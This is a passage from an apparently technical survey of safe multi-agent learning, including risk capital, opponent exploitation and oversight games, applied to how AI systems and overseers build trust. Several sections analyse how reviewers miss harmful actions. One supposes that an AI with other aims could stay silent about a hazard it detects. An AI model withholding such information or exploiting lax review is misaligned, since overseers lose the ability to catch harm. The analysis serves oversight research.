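They call the result "no-violation", but this means only that the average violation per round tends to zero. Their bound on the total violation after $T$ rounds grows as $\sqrt{T}$, multiplied by a factor for how hard the constraint is to learn. Ignoring that factor, the bound on the total rises from 100 after 10,000 rounds to 1,000 after a million, while the bound on the average falls from 0.01 to 0.001. In their example of a heating system, a few uncomfortable hours are tolerable, but when harm can't be undone, the growing total is the relevant measure.

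In this model, each player's reward depends on what the other players do, but its constraints depend only on its own action and the context. But the harm an AI system's action does often depends on whether the overseer catches it. The context could include the overseer's attention, but the system would then have to observe that attention before each action.

### Assuming the other player's worst move

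In an appendix to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023), the other player's moves do affect safety. Some states are unsafe in themselves. Working backwards from the last step of an episode, the learner adds further states to the unsafe set:

$$\mathcal U_h=\mathcal U_{h+1}\cup\{s:\text{for every action } a,\text{ some move } b \text{ can lead from } s \text{ into } \mathcal U_{h+1}\}.$$

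Here $a$ is the learner's action at step $h$ and $b$ is the other player's. An action is safe only if it cannot lead into the unsafe set, whatever the other player does.

Suppose a coding agent can submit a change that would destroy data if it went live, and a reviewer can either check the change or approve it unread. Under this definition, submitting the change is unsafe however careful the reviewer has been so far, because the agent may take only actions that would be safe even if the reviewer approved everything unread. The agent then doesn't need to predict what the reviewer will do, but most of the benefit of having a reviewer is lost.

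The learner does not know at first which moves are dangerous. It treats everything as safe until it has seen otherwise, so it can break the limit. Xiong and colleagues proved that the total positive violation, counted at every step, is of the order of

$$\sqrt{ST}+S^2ABH^2,$$

for $S$ states, $H$ steps per episode and $T$ steps in all. The last term covers surprises. Each time a combination of actions leads somewhere it has never led before, the rest of the episode may be unsafe. With five states, four actions for each player, 20 steps per episode and a million steps in all, the first term is about 2,200 and the last is 160,000. The number of surprises is limited, but not when they happen. A player that has behaved well for 900,000 steps can make a harmful move for the first time in the next one.

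### Learners on the same side

The guarantees are stronger when the learners share an objective. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, a network of $N$ agents must earn at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of a known baseline's reward in every round. In each episode, a randomly chosen agent picks an action, and all the agents repeat it while exchanging results with their neighbours until each has a good estimate of the network's average reward.

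These repetitions slow the learning. By the thousandth episode, ten well-connected agents (0.5 on the paper's connectivity measure, which lies between 0 and 1) repeat each action about nine times, and ten poorly connected agents (0.99) repeat each about 70 times. But pooling the data reduces regret by a factor of about $\sqrt N$, and the safety requirement adds only a lower-order term.

The floor applies to the average over the network, so an action that earns 0.9 for one agent and 0.1 for another averages 0.5 and may pass, even though the second agent does badly in every round. The agents also have no reason to distrust each other, and none changes its behaviour in response to another's, so they are effectively one learner with slow internal communication. An overseer and an AI system may share a goal, but nobody can be sure that they do, which is why the overseer is there.

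### A budget made of the other player's mistakes

When the other player may be hostile, a learner can fall back on its minimax strategy, the one with the highest guaranteed payoff against any opponent. That payoff is called the minimax value. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each throw at random with equal probability guarantees an average of zero. This guarantee holds however the other player changes, which is an advantage over the drifting default in the previous section.

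Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, asked whether a player can take advantage of a weak opponent without giving up that guarantee. According to Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, they had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, and then disproved their own conjecture. The player keeps a running balance $k$ of what the opponent's mistakes have given it, and risks no more than that. After each round, the balance changes to

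$$k_{t+1}=k_t+u(\sigma_t,b_t)-v,$$

where $v$ is the minimax value and $u(\sigma_t,b_t)$ is the average payoff of the player's strategy $\sigma_t$ against the move $b_t$ that the opponent made.

Suppose we add a fourth throw to rock-paper-scissors that only the opponent can make, and that loses one unit to everything. The player starts with the minimax strategy and a balance of zero. If the opponent makes the bad throw once, the balance rises to 1. The player has noticed that the opponent favours rock, so it would like to play paper every time. Paper can lose at most 1 in a round, to scissors, and the balance now covers that loss. If the opponent throws scissors, the balance returns to zero and the player goes back to the minimax strategy. If the opponent throws rock, the balance rises to 2.

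Lucky wins don't add to the player's balance. If the player chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal probability and happens to beat paper with scissors, the balance stays the same because the player's expected payoff against paper was zero. If lucky wins did add to the balance, the player could lose its minimax guarantee by risking gains that came from chance.

This works like the conservative bandits' budget, except that the floor equals the minimax value, so playing safe adds to the budget only when the opponent makes a mistake that lowers its expected payoff against the safe strategy. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no such mistakes. An opponent who always throws rock still breaks even on average against a player who mixes the three moves equally, so the budget stays at zero and the player can never safely switch to paper.

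An earlier rule by McCracken and Bowling added a small free allowance each round, such as $1/t$ in round $t$. The average allowance approaches zero, but the total reaches about 10 after 10,000 rounds and keeps growing. As with the "no-violation" result, the guarantee holds only for the long-run average.

Two-player no-limit poker has about $10^{161}$ decision points, too many to calculate an exact minimax strategy, so Jeary and Turrini set the floor at the worst result that the player's *approximate* strategy could suffer. If that strategy can lose at most 0.02 units per hand, the floor after 1,000 hands is a loss of 20 units. This lower floor also makes the budget easier to earn, because an opponent adds to the budget just by failing to find the strategy's weak points.

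### Starting with a little to lose

A player in ordinary rock-paper-scissors could start learning if it accepted a small fixed loss. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) proved that a total expected loss of at most 1 is enough for a run of any length. The player observes only its own result in each round.

At first, the method plays the minimax strategy almost all the time and gives a small weight to an ordinary learning algorithm. Whenever the results show that another strategy would have done much better than minimax, the method doubles this weight and restarts the learner. In a million rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the weight starts at about 1 in 4,400 and reaches 100% after at most 13 doublings. The learner loses very little early on because it plays so rarely, and by the time its weight is large, it has gained enough to cover what it might lose.

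The player's regret against the best fixed strategy is of order $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the terms in the proof add up to a regret bound of about 118,000 over the million rounds. A player could gain up to 500,000 against an opponent who always throws rock, so the bound is useful at that length. At 10,000 rounds, the bound is larger than the possible gain.

The minimax strategy must use every action at least occasionally, because otherwise the player would learn nothing about the unused actions while playing safe. Lattimore showed earlier that if the safe strategy is a single action, no learner can keep its loss relative to that action bounded by a constant and still have sublinear regret against the other actions. This is why a conservative bandit with one default needs a floor below the default's value, and why an AI system whose safe option is to do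 nothing cannot use this method.

The gains are guaranteed only if the opponent's moves do not depend on the player's, but the limit on losses holds even if they do. Bounding what the player could gain from an opponent who reacts would require accounting for policy regret.

### A fixed allowance for each hand

Two methods from 2026 let the player risk a set amount in every hand instead of making it earn a budget first. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026), a poker program tracks how often its opponent takes each kind of action and reacts only when a frequency clearly differs from its equilibrium value. It then calculates a strategy against the opponent's apparent habits, works out how much a perfect opponent could win against that strategy, and plays it only if that amount is within the allowance. A wrong model of the opponent can therefore reduce the program's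 winnings but can't make it risk more than the allowance.

Li and Huang tested this method on Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker, with 24 scripted opponents and an allowance of 0.15 chips per hand. The method earned about six times as much as one that waited for proof of profit before changing its play. A simpler method used the same information but mixed the equilibrium strategy with a full counter-strategy. A perfect opponent could have won 2.04 chips per hand against it, nearly 14 times the allowance. Partial responses carried much less risk relative to their gains. Against one opponent, a half-strength response got 46% of the possible gain with 6% of the exposure.

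The limit held in all 36,000 audited hands, across three games. But the allowance is per hand, so over a match of 800 hands the expected loss could reach 120 chips. The check also requires a game small enough for the program to calculate the perfect reply exactly.

*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) uses a loss allowance to gather information. Players who fold do not show their cards, so the hands shown at the end are a biased sample, and collecting more of them only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Guo's program sometimes plays on to see what the opponent holds, using only strategies whose worst-case loss is within the allowance. The first part of the allowance yields the most information, and further increases yield less and less. In a simulation of a million hands, these probes raised by 43% the gain that the program could guarantee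 against one type of opponent. The limit on worst-case loss holds even if the opponent adapts, but the estimates assume that the opponent's habits are fixed.

These are zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* extends a chosen safety margin to games where both players can gain. Their agent weighs its confidence in a prediction of the other player against the risk it is willing to take.

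### Investing in a partner

When both players can gain, a player with a budget for losses can risk trusting the other. Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proposed a method for doing this, called ARCTIC, in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*. They call the amount of payoff a player is willing to lose "risk capital". The method applies to social dilemmas, games in which two players do best together by cooperating but each has a reason not to.

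They studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting is always better for the individual, and the Stag Hunt, in which cooperating is best if the partner also cooperates. The minimax value is 0.25 per round in both games, and a player can guarantee it by defecting. The table shows the payoffs and how each outcome changes the agent's capital.

| Agent | Partner | Prisoner's Dilemma: payoff | Change in capital | Stag Hunt: payoff | Change in capital |
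|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 0.75 | +0.50 | 1 | +0.75 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| defects | cooperates | 1 | +0.75 | 0.75 | +0.50 |
| defects | defects | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Each round of ARCTIC goes as follows:

1. The agent has risk capital $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, normally 0 at the start.
2. It assumes that with probability $1-\epsilon$ the partner will do whatever is worst for it. With probability $\epsilon$, it assumes that the partner rewards cooperation above a certain level with more cooperation later, and punishes anything less.
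3. It plays the strategy with the highest expected payoff under these assumptions.
4. It updates its capital to
$$\epsilon\leftarrow\min\big(\epsilon+\mathbb E[u]-v,\;1\big),$$
where $\mathbb E[u]$ is the expected payoff of its strategy against what the partner did and $v$ is the minimax value.

This is Ganzfried and Sandholm's balance with a ceiling, which matters when a partner turns hostile after a long good record. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 100 rounds of mutual cooperation would build a balance of 50 without the ceiling, enough to cover 200 betrayals, but with the ceiling four betrayals use up the balance.

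### Why a small risk grows quickly

Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma starts with capital of 0.0025 and never risks more than it has. Cooperating with a defector loses 0.25, so the agent can cooperate with probability at most 1% in the first round. Its partner copies the agent's rate of cooperation from the previous round.

In round 1, the agent cooperates 1% of the time and the partner doesn't cooperate, so the agent loses its capital. In round 2, the agent defects and the partner cooperates 1% of the time. This earns the agent 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075, three times what it risked, and it invests that in round 3.

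| Round | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 | 0.2025 | 0.6075 |
| Affordable rate of cooperation | 1% | 3% | 9% | 27% | 81% | 100% |

By round 11, the agent has enough capital to cooperate every time. With a thousandth of the initial capital, it would reach that point in round 23, only 12 rounds later. If the partner never responds, the agent loses 0.0025 in the first round and nothing after that.

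Roman and colleagues proved a general limit on this growth. They assume that the agent's expected payoff exceeds the minimax value by at most $d$ times its own rate of cooperation in the previous round. If $\ell$ is the loss from cooperating with a defector, the affordable rate $\alpha_k$ in round $k$ grows no faster than

$$\alpha_k=\alpha_{k-1}+\frac{d}{\ell}\,\alpha_{k-2}.$$

When $d=\ell$, this is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, and the rate grows by a factor of about 1.62 per round. In the example, $d=0.75$ and $\ell=0.25$, so the formula allows growth by a factor of 2.3 per round. The actual factor is about 1.7, because the formula leaves out what the agent loses by cooperating. In either case, the wait for full cooperation grows only with the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$. The reward lost during the wait does not depend on how long the game continues afterwards, so in a long game a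 tiny initial risk is enough to get nearly all the benefit of cooperation.

ARCTIC takes more risk than the agent in the example. In some of the simulations, each round's payoffs count for 90% as much as those in the round before. If the agent believes that a cooperative partner will respond fully, cooperating now could bring it up to 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 in the future. Under Roman and colleagues' condition, it then cooperates as soon as its capital reaches 0.25/6.75, or about 0.04. If the partner betrays it in that round, it loses 0.25 and its capital falls well below zero, so the capital is not a strict limit on the loss in a single round. Their safety result allows for this by multiplying the capital by the range of possible payoffs, which is much larger than 1 over a whole game.

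### Two cautious players

The wait is short only if the partner responds to the first small risk. Two ARCTIC agents that both start with no capital have nothing to invest, so each assumes the worst and defects. Mutual defection changes neither balance, so by the update rule they would defect forever. Random actions can break the deadlock. In Roman and colleagues' simulations, 5% of actions were random, so an agent sometimes cooperated by mistake. It then lost up to 0.25 and added 0.75 to a defecting partner's capital in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

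They also trained small neural networks to play both games and measured the average scores over 100 rounds. They trained the trusting agent in the table to believe that cooperation always encourages its partner.

| Players | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 75 | 100 |
| Both always defect | 25 | 25 |
| Two ARCTIC agents, no initial capital | 34.1 | 27.0 |
| Two ARCTIC agents, initial capital 1 | 45.4 | 73.4 |
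| ARCTIC against a defector, no initial capital | 24.8 | 24.9 |
| ARCTIC against a defector, initial capital 1 | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| Trusting agent against a defector | 9.9 | 0.3 |

Without initial capital, two ARCTIC agents playing each other got only 18% of the possible gain from cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 3% in the Stag Hunt. With initial capital of 1, they got 41% and 64%, an increase of 11 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 46 in the Stag Hunt. Against a defector, the initial capital increased an agent's loss by about 0.2 points in each game, out of the 25 that a player can guarantee.

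So two cautious learners can keep each other from building up budget, because each needs the other to cooperate first. The Stag Hunt result is the more striking because ordinary reinforcement learners do well in that game. Two of them playing together scored 99.5 each, though the same learner scored only 0.1 against a defector. An ARCTIC agent paired with an ordinary learner scored 94, so its caution did it little harm when the partner took the first risk. The partner scored 79, because the ARCTIC agent still defected in about a fifth of the rounds.

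The starvation was only partial, and it depended on the setup. In simulations that calculated the best response exactly, two ARCTIC agents learned to cooperate fully in the Stag Hunt within 100 rounds if they expected enough cooperation from each other. The networks were small, and the results came from three training runs. Scores were measured after training had ended, so during the test the agents adapted to each other only through their changing capital.

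Roman and colleagues also point out that the floor does not guarantee a fair share. A partner that cooperates just often enough to keep the agent slightly above 0.25 per round could take most of the benefit. The method also requires knowing the minimax value and being able to tell what counts as cooperation.

### Do AI systems and overseers starve each other?

The same deadlock could occur between an AI system and its overseer. A hospital might let a diagnostic system act without review only after it has a good record of doing so. If the system won't act without review until the hospital has shown that it will allow this, neither produces the evidence the other needs. Judging by the ARCTIC scores, a small initial allowance, such as leaving one low-risk case in a hundred unreviewed, could bring benefits that far outweigh the risk.

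Anthropic's approval figures for coding agents, however, suggest the opposite. Overseers trust the agent before it has done much to earn that trust, so the more likely failure is that they allow more risk than its record justifies.

An overseer may also miscalculate the balance. An ARCTIC agent always knows what payoff it received, whereas a reviewer who misses a harmful action records it as a good one. Suppose a reviewer who always trusts the system uses the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, the system defects in 80% of rounds, and the reviewer notices 17% of the defections, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions. The true capital then falls by 0.10 per round on average, while the reviewer's estimate of it rises by about 0.40.

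The minimax value is also harder to use for an AI system and its overseer than in a matrix game. The overseer's natural minimax value is the result of doing the work without the AI system, as long as people keep the skills to do it. For the AI system, the worst possible overseer approves everything, so its safe strategy can include only actions that need no oversight, as in Xiong and colleagues' model.

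Finally, risk capital measures only a player's own possible losses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that trusts the wrong partner loses its own points. But when a hospital and a diagnostic system trust each other too soon, the patient bears much of the loss, which may not appear in either player's balance. Both players can therefore stay within their budgets while patients suffer more harm than they would have accepted.

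## How much harm occurs before an AI system and its overseer settle?

Risk capital limits what each player can lose, but it does not predict how long two players will take to settle or how much harm they will do in the meantime. Predicting these requires a model of what the AI system and its overseer each know and want, and how they learn. A few recent models give partial answers.

### To act or to ask

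*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) puts a control layer around an AI system that has finished training. At every step, the system's existing policy proposes an action. A separate policy, which is still learning, either "plays" (goes ahead with the proposal) or "asks". At the same time, the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee".

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | the proposal goes ahead | the proposal goes ahead |
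| AI asks | the proposal goes ahead | the human may replace the action or shut the system down |

The human cannot override the AI when it plays, meaning that it acts without asking. Overman and Bayati wanted to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible, so safety depends on the AI choosing to ask. This overseer has less power than someone who can interrupt a coding agent at any time.

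In the main version, both players receive the same reward. It drops sharply whenever the system carries out an unsafe action, and slightly each time the AI asks or the human oversees.

### Climbing the same hill

A shared reward makes this a Markov potential game. In such a game, a single function $\Phi$ of both players' policies, the potential, tracks what each player gains by changing its own policy. If player $i$ switches from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$ while the other keeps to $\pi_{-i}$, then

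$$V^i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V^i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=\Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}),$$

where $V^i$ is the player's expected total reward. With a shared reward, $\Phi$ is simply the value that both players receive.

Overman and Bayati use the potential to prove that if the AI gains by playing instead of asking in a given situation, the human does not lose. The AI's gain equals the rise in the potential. The human's value changes by the same amount, plus the change in a term that depends only on the AI's policy, which they assume does not fall when the AI asks less. They extend the result to a series of such changes, but only while the human's policy stays fixed, so it does not cover cases where both learn.

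If the players' rewards differ by private amounts of at most $\kappa$ per step, the human can lose up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ from such a change, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. With $\kappa=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 200, equal to the total penalty for four unsafe actions at 50 each.

For learning, both players use policy gradient. Each works out how its value would change if it made an action slightly more likely, and takes a small step in the direction that raises the value fastest. In a potential game, each player's slope is also the slope of the potential, so two players who climb separately are climbing the same hill. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, proved that with exact slopes and small enough steps,

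$$\Phi(\pi^{(t+1)})-\Phi(\pi^{(t)})\;\ge\;\frac{(1-\gamma)^3}{4n\gamma A}\,\big\lVert\pi^{(t+1)}-\pi^{(t)}\big\rVert^2$$

for $n$ players with at most $A$ actions each. The right side is never negative, so the joint value never falls. The steps have to be small because each player's slope assumes that the other stands still, and two large steps at once can overshoot.

With two players, two actions and $\gamma=0.99$, the theorem allows a step size of about 0.00000013. With that step size, the bound on the number of updates needed to come within 0.1 of an equilibrium is at least 7.6 quadrillion in a world of 120 states. In their experiments, Leonardos and colleagues used steps thousands of times larger than the theorem allows. Every run converged with these steps, but runs with steps another ten times larger did not converge reliably.

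### A rising value can still end badly

Even when the joint value never falls, the players may settle on a harmful pair of policies. Suppose there is one risky step, and the system does 50 units of harm unless the AI asks and the human oversees. Asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each. If the AI asks with probability $p$ and the human oversees with probability $q$, the joint value is

$$-50(1-pq)-0.1p-0.1q.$$

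Asking more often helps only if $50q$ is greater than 0.1, so the human must already oversee more than 0.2% of the time. Likewise, overseeing more often helps only if the AI already asks more than 0.2% of the time. If both start at 50%, they reach full oversight. If both start at 0.1%, each stops because its effort is wasted. In that case the joint value rises at every update, from −50.00015 to −50, and the harm occurs every time. Two cautious players without risk capital got stuck in a similar way.

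The theorem guarantees only that the players will approach *some* equilibrium, and never asking and never overseeing is one, so the outcome depends on where they start. The minimum rate at which each player needs the other to intervene is also much higher when oversight costs more. If asking and overseeing cost 3 each and together prevent an expected harm of 32, that minimum is just over 9%.

### Noise and exploration

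Real learners estimate the slope from a limited number of episodes, and the estimate can be wrong enough that an update lowers the joint value. They also have to try every action now and then, including playing at a dangerous step. Under these conditions, Leonardos and colleagues guarantee only that, on average, at least one of the policies reached during learning is close to an equilibrium. Their theorem puts no useful limit on the harm done before the players settle.

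Noise also slows learning. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports that coming within $\epsilon$ of an equilibrium takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ updates with exact gradients, and $1/\epsilon^5$ samples when the gradients must be estimated. For $\epsilon=0.01$, that is 10,000 updates compared with 10 billion samples, ignoring constant factors.

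### Lava on a grid

Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a 10-by-12 grid. They trained an agent to reach a goal by the quickest route and then put lava at three points along it. The agent's original policy stayed fixed and led through all three. The simulated overseer could detect lava but had no information about the route to the goal, so its corrections were random safe moves. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe move and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing.

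Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 iterations of training. At first, both players intervened about half the time. By the end, they did so in 28% of steps, mostly near the lava. In a second version, only the AI received the 0.05 penalty for asking, and only the human received the 0.5 penalty for overseeing. Violations again fell to zero, with the AI asking in about 40% of steps and the human overseeing in about 32%.

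These figures measure the policies at checkpoints, not the harm done during training. At each checkpoint, Overman and Bayati ran 50 episodes in which both players always took the action they currently preferred. During training, the players choose actions at random according to their policies. If the AI system asks half the time and the overseer independently oversees half the time, both happen in only a quarter of steps.

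Overman and Bayati do not report the total number of violations in training. Each iteration used 32 episodes, so the first 2,500 iterations took 80,000 episodes. If the 15% is a share of episodes and it fell linearly to zero, a rough estimate is 6,000 violations. The real number was probably higher, since the players were also exploring. These violations do not matter in a simulation, but they would for a robot learning beside a real hazard.

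### Two language models learn to coordinate

The more realistic test used 144 simulated tasks in which an AI assistant works with tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to unlock the front door from 8 p.m. for everyone invited to a party. The assistant might pick the wrong guests, or give them permanent access because the user named no end time. If nobody checks, it makes these mistakes with probabilities of 80% and 75%, and each mistake deducts 40 points. Asking and overseeing each deduct 3 points. Checking only the two risky steps earns about 21 points on average, while never checking loses 32 and checking everything loses 18.

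Both players were copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters, each with its own small set of trainable weights. Overman and Bayati trained them on 114 tasks and tested them on the other 30. Over ten runs, the average reward rose from about −20 to 8.4 in tests and to 3.5 in training, where the players still explored. By the end, the AI asked and the "human" oversaw at about 99% of risky steps, and each did so at less than 4% of safe ones. Progress was uneven, partly because each update relied on only 16 episodes.

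During training, each player took a random action 10% of the time. With two options, half of those random actions are wrong, so at least one player failed to intervene at roughly one risky step in ten. In the party example, this lowers the reward by about 3 points per risky step, enough to explain most of the difference between the two final rewards.

A rough count of violations suggests that exploration may do more harm than initial ignorance. At the start, each player intervened at about 85% of risky steps, which would leave about 28% unprotected if the two chose independently. Both rates approached 100% within 50 iterations, or 800 episodes. If the gap closed linearly and every task carried the same risks as the party example, this period produced about 170 violations. Exploration at 10% would add about 360 over the remaining 2,400 episodes of a full-length run. A system that must limit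 its total harm therefore needs to reduce exploration once it has learned enough.

The test shows that two models can learn to coordinate without a central controller. It is weaker evidence about people, because the "human" was a language model instructed to oversee risky actions. It did not get tired or bored, or become less careful after a month without incidents. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, built the tasks and set the probability of harm at each risky step. The reward also penalized both harm and use of the overseer's attention, so part of the improvement came from asking fewer needless questions.

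### What the robot knows and the operator does not

The Oversight Game leaves out private information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds it on both sides. The AI knows whether its proposal is dangerous but not what the human values, while the human knows what they value but not whether the proposal is dangerous. The AI again chooses whether to play or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. No physical effects carry over between rounds, which makes exact calculations possible.

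Tong's main example is a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator cannot see from the floor. If the shelf is sound, the move is worth 430 on average. If the bracket is broken, the move is worth −840 on average, because the stack falls 70% of the time, at a loss of 1,000, and the item drops 20% of the time, at a loss of 700.

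The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so the proposal seems to be worth

$$0.7\times430-0.3\times840=49.$$

This is positive, so the operator would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. The operator oversees only when the believed chance of a hazard is above $430/(430+840)$, or about 34%. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and the robot expects it to change nothing, so it doesn't ask, and the hazardous move goes ahead.

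Now suppose the robot asks only when it knows of a hazard, and the operator knows this. A request then proves there is a hazard, so the operator stops the move whatever they believed before. The robot puts the chance that this operator minds the damage at 50%. Asking when there is a hazard therefore avoids an expected loss of 0.5 × 840 = 420, while the request itself adds a loss of 100. Asking would be worthwhile even if the chance were only 12%.

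This leaves a region of avoidable harm, which Tong calls a "slab". It contains every case where the robot is at least 12% confident that the operator would want to stop a hazardous move, and the operator thinks a hazard is at most 34% likely. An operator who becomes less worried about hazards after a clean record moves deeper into this region.

### The wait before oversight starts

If the robot keeps playing, the operator eventually learns from the results. Tong assumes that the hazard persists from round to round and that the operator updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The number of rounds $\tau$ before oversight starts then satisfies

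$$\frac{L}{\eta}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[\tau]\;\le\;\frac{L+M}{\eta}.$$

To illustrate the three quantities, suppose a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one −14. Bad outcomes occur 10% of the time if the proposal is hazardous and 5% if it is safe. The proposal is then worth −0.5 per round if hazardous and 0.25 if safe, so oversight is worthwhile once the human thinks the probability of a hazard is above one-third. The human initially puts that probability at 5%.

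In terms of odds, the human starts at 1 to 19 and has to get past 1 to 2, which is a 9.5-fold increase. A bad outcome is twice as likely under a hazard, so it doubles the odds. A good outcome is slightly less likely under a hazard, so it multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions:

- $L=\ln 9.5=2.25$ is the distance to the threshold.
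- $\eta=0.1\ln 2+0.9\ln(0.9/0.95)=0.0207$ is the average progress per round when the hazard is real.
- $M=\ln 2=0.69$ is the largest possible step towards the threshold.

By Wald's identity, the average total progress equals $\eta$ times the average number of rounds. When the human crosses the threshold, the total exceeds $L$ by no more than the last step, which is at most $M$. The expected wait is therefore between 109 and 143 rounds. Each round loses 0.5 on average compared with stopping the proposal, so the expected loss before oversight starts is about 55 to 71 units.

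The table shows how the result changes with the human's initial belief and with the hazard itself.

| Case | Expected wait in rounds | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Initial belief 5% | 109 to 143 | 55 to 71 |
| Initial belief 1% | 189 to 222 | 94 to 111 |
| Initial belief 0.1% | 301 to 334 | 150 to 167 |
| Initial belief 5%, bad outcomes in 7% of hazardous rounds | 1,210 to 1,299 | 60 to 65 |

Each tenfold drop in the initial belief adds about 111 rounds. The milder hazard in the last row takes about ten times as long to detect but does a tenth as much harm per round, so the total loss is almost the same.

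The wait before oversight starts can vary widely between runs, but the loss varies less, because the bad outcomes that cause the loss also alert the human. If the first four outcomes are bad, oversight starts after four rounds with a loss of 56. If oversight starts only after 350 rounds, 29 of the outcomes have been bad, and the loss is 85.

This depends on the human noticing every bad outcome. If they unknowingly miss half of them, a hazardous proposal appears to fail 5% of the time, the same rate as a safe one, and on average the evidence moves the human away from the threshold. The chance that they ever start to oversee is then at most 1 in 9.5, or about 11%. If they never do, the loss grows by 0.5 per round for as long as the system runs.

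The bound also requires that every outcome be possible whether or not there is a hazard. This is not true in the warehouse, where a falling stack proves that the bracket is broken. Even an apparently normal pick, which happens in the other 10% of hazardous rounds, raises the operator's belief from 30% to 46%. The operator therefore starts overseeing after one round, but that round has an expected loss of 840.

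### One credible request

A credible request for help is much faster. Tong assumes that the human decides whether to oversee at the same time as the AI decides whether to ask, so a request takes effect only in the next round. In the example with the 5% belief, the expected loss falls from between 55 and 71 to 0.5, plus the cost of asking. If the human could respond within the same round, the loss of 0.5 would also disappear.

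Tong compares a robot that asks in every hazardous round with one that never asks and receives no oversight. In the warehouse, asking is better if the probability that the human minds the harm is above $0.12/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for future rewards. Tong has not compared asking with waiting for the human to learn, and the best combination of the two remains an open problem.

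Requests are credible only if the AI rarely asks without reason. In the example, if the AI always asks when there is a hazard but also asks in 20% of safe rounds, a request raises the human's belief that there is a hazard from 5% to only 21%, and the human still trusts. A single request is enough to change the human's decision only if the AI asks in at most about 10.5% of safe rounds. Coding agents that ask permission for routine steps probably ask more often than this, which may be one reason people approve almost everything.

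The AI must also have an incentive to reveal the hazard. In Tong's model it does, because both players share a reward and the robot is uncertain only about which outcomes the operator cares about. A system with other aims could stay silent, and the human would again have to learn from accidents.

### When people are still learning what they want

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a human who is still learning what they value, whereas Tong's human has fixed values and knows them. Someone trying different ways to organise a desk, for example, may not yet know which works best. In each round, the human suggests an option, and the robot either follows the suggestion or picks something else. The human then sees the reward, but the robot never does.

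A robot can easily help a human who already knows what they want and only makes random mistakes, by picking whatever the human has suggested most often. Suppose one of two options is better by 0.2, and the human suggests it 80% of the time. Chan and colleagues' bound on the robot's total expected regret is then 1, however long the run lasts.

The same robot can fail with a human who is still learning. Suppose the familiar desk layout is worth 0.5 a day and a new one is worth 0.6 on average, but the first few days with the new one go badly. The human returns to the familiar layout, and the robot treats this as a firm preference and keeps the desk that way. Neither learns that the new layout is better, so they lose an average of 0.1 a day for as long as they work together. Chan and colleagues proved that this kind of failure occurs with positive probability.

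To prevent it, the robot can try every option from time to time, less and less often, so that the human sees how each one turns out. Eventually the pair makes the best choice in almost all rounds, provided that the human most often suggests whatever has worked best so far. But the robot now explores on the human's behalf, and the method does not limit the early losses.

Chan and colleagues also found that people who learn better on their own are not always easier to help. A person using one simple strategy repeats an option after a success and switches after a failure. Without help, this person keeps returning to poor options, and regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But the robot can infer from each suggestion whether the last round succeeded, so it can learn as if it saw the rewards itself. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this strategy had a regret of 3.5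 with a robot's help, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help.

A robot that misjudges how a human learns can leave them worse off than no help would. For a human who mostly picked the best option so far and sometimes a random one, a robot with the right model of that learning added 2.1 units of reward over 50 rounds, while one that assumed the human already knew what they wanted reduced the reward by 4.0. That assumption led to less reward than no help for four of the five learning strategies tested. All the humans were simulated, and each followed one fixed learning rule. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) simulated a risk-averse human in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, and the robot's help brought only a small gain that could have been due to chance.

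### When both sides use a learning algorithm

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the human and the assistant an algorithm each and proves a bound on what the pair loses while both learn. In each round, the human sees what they currently want and acts. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward. They start with no common language, so the human's actions have to both earn reward and convey information.

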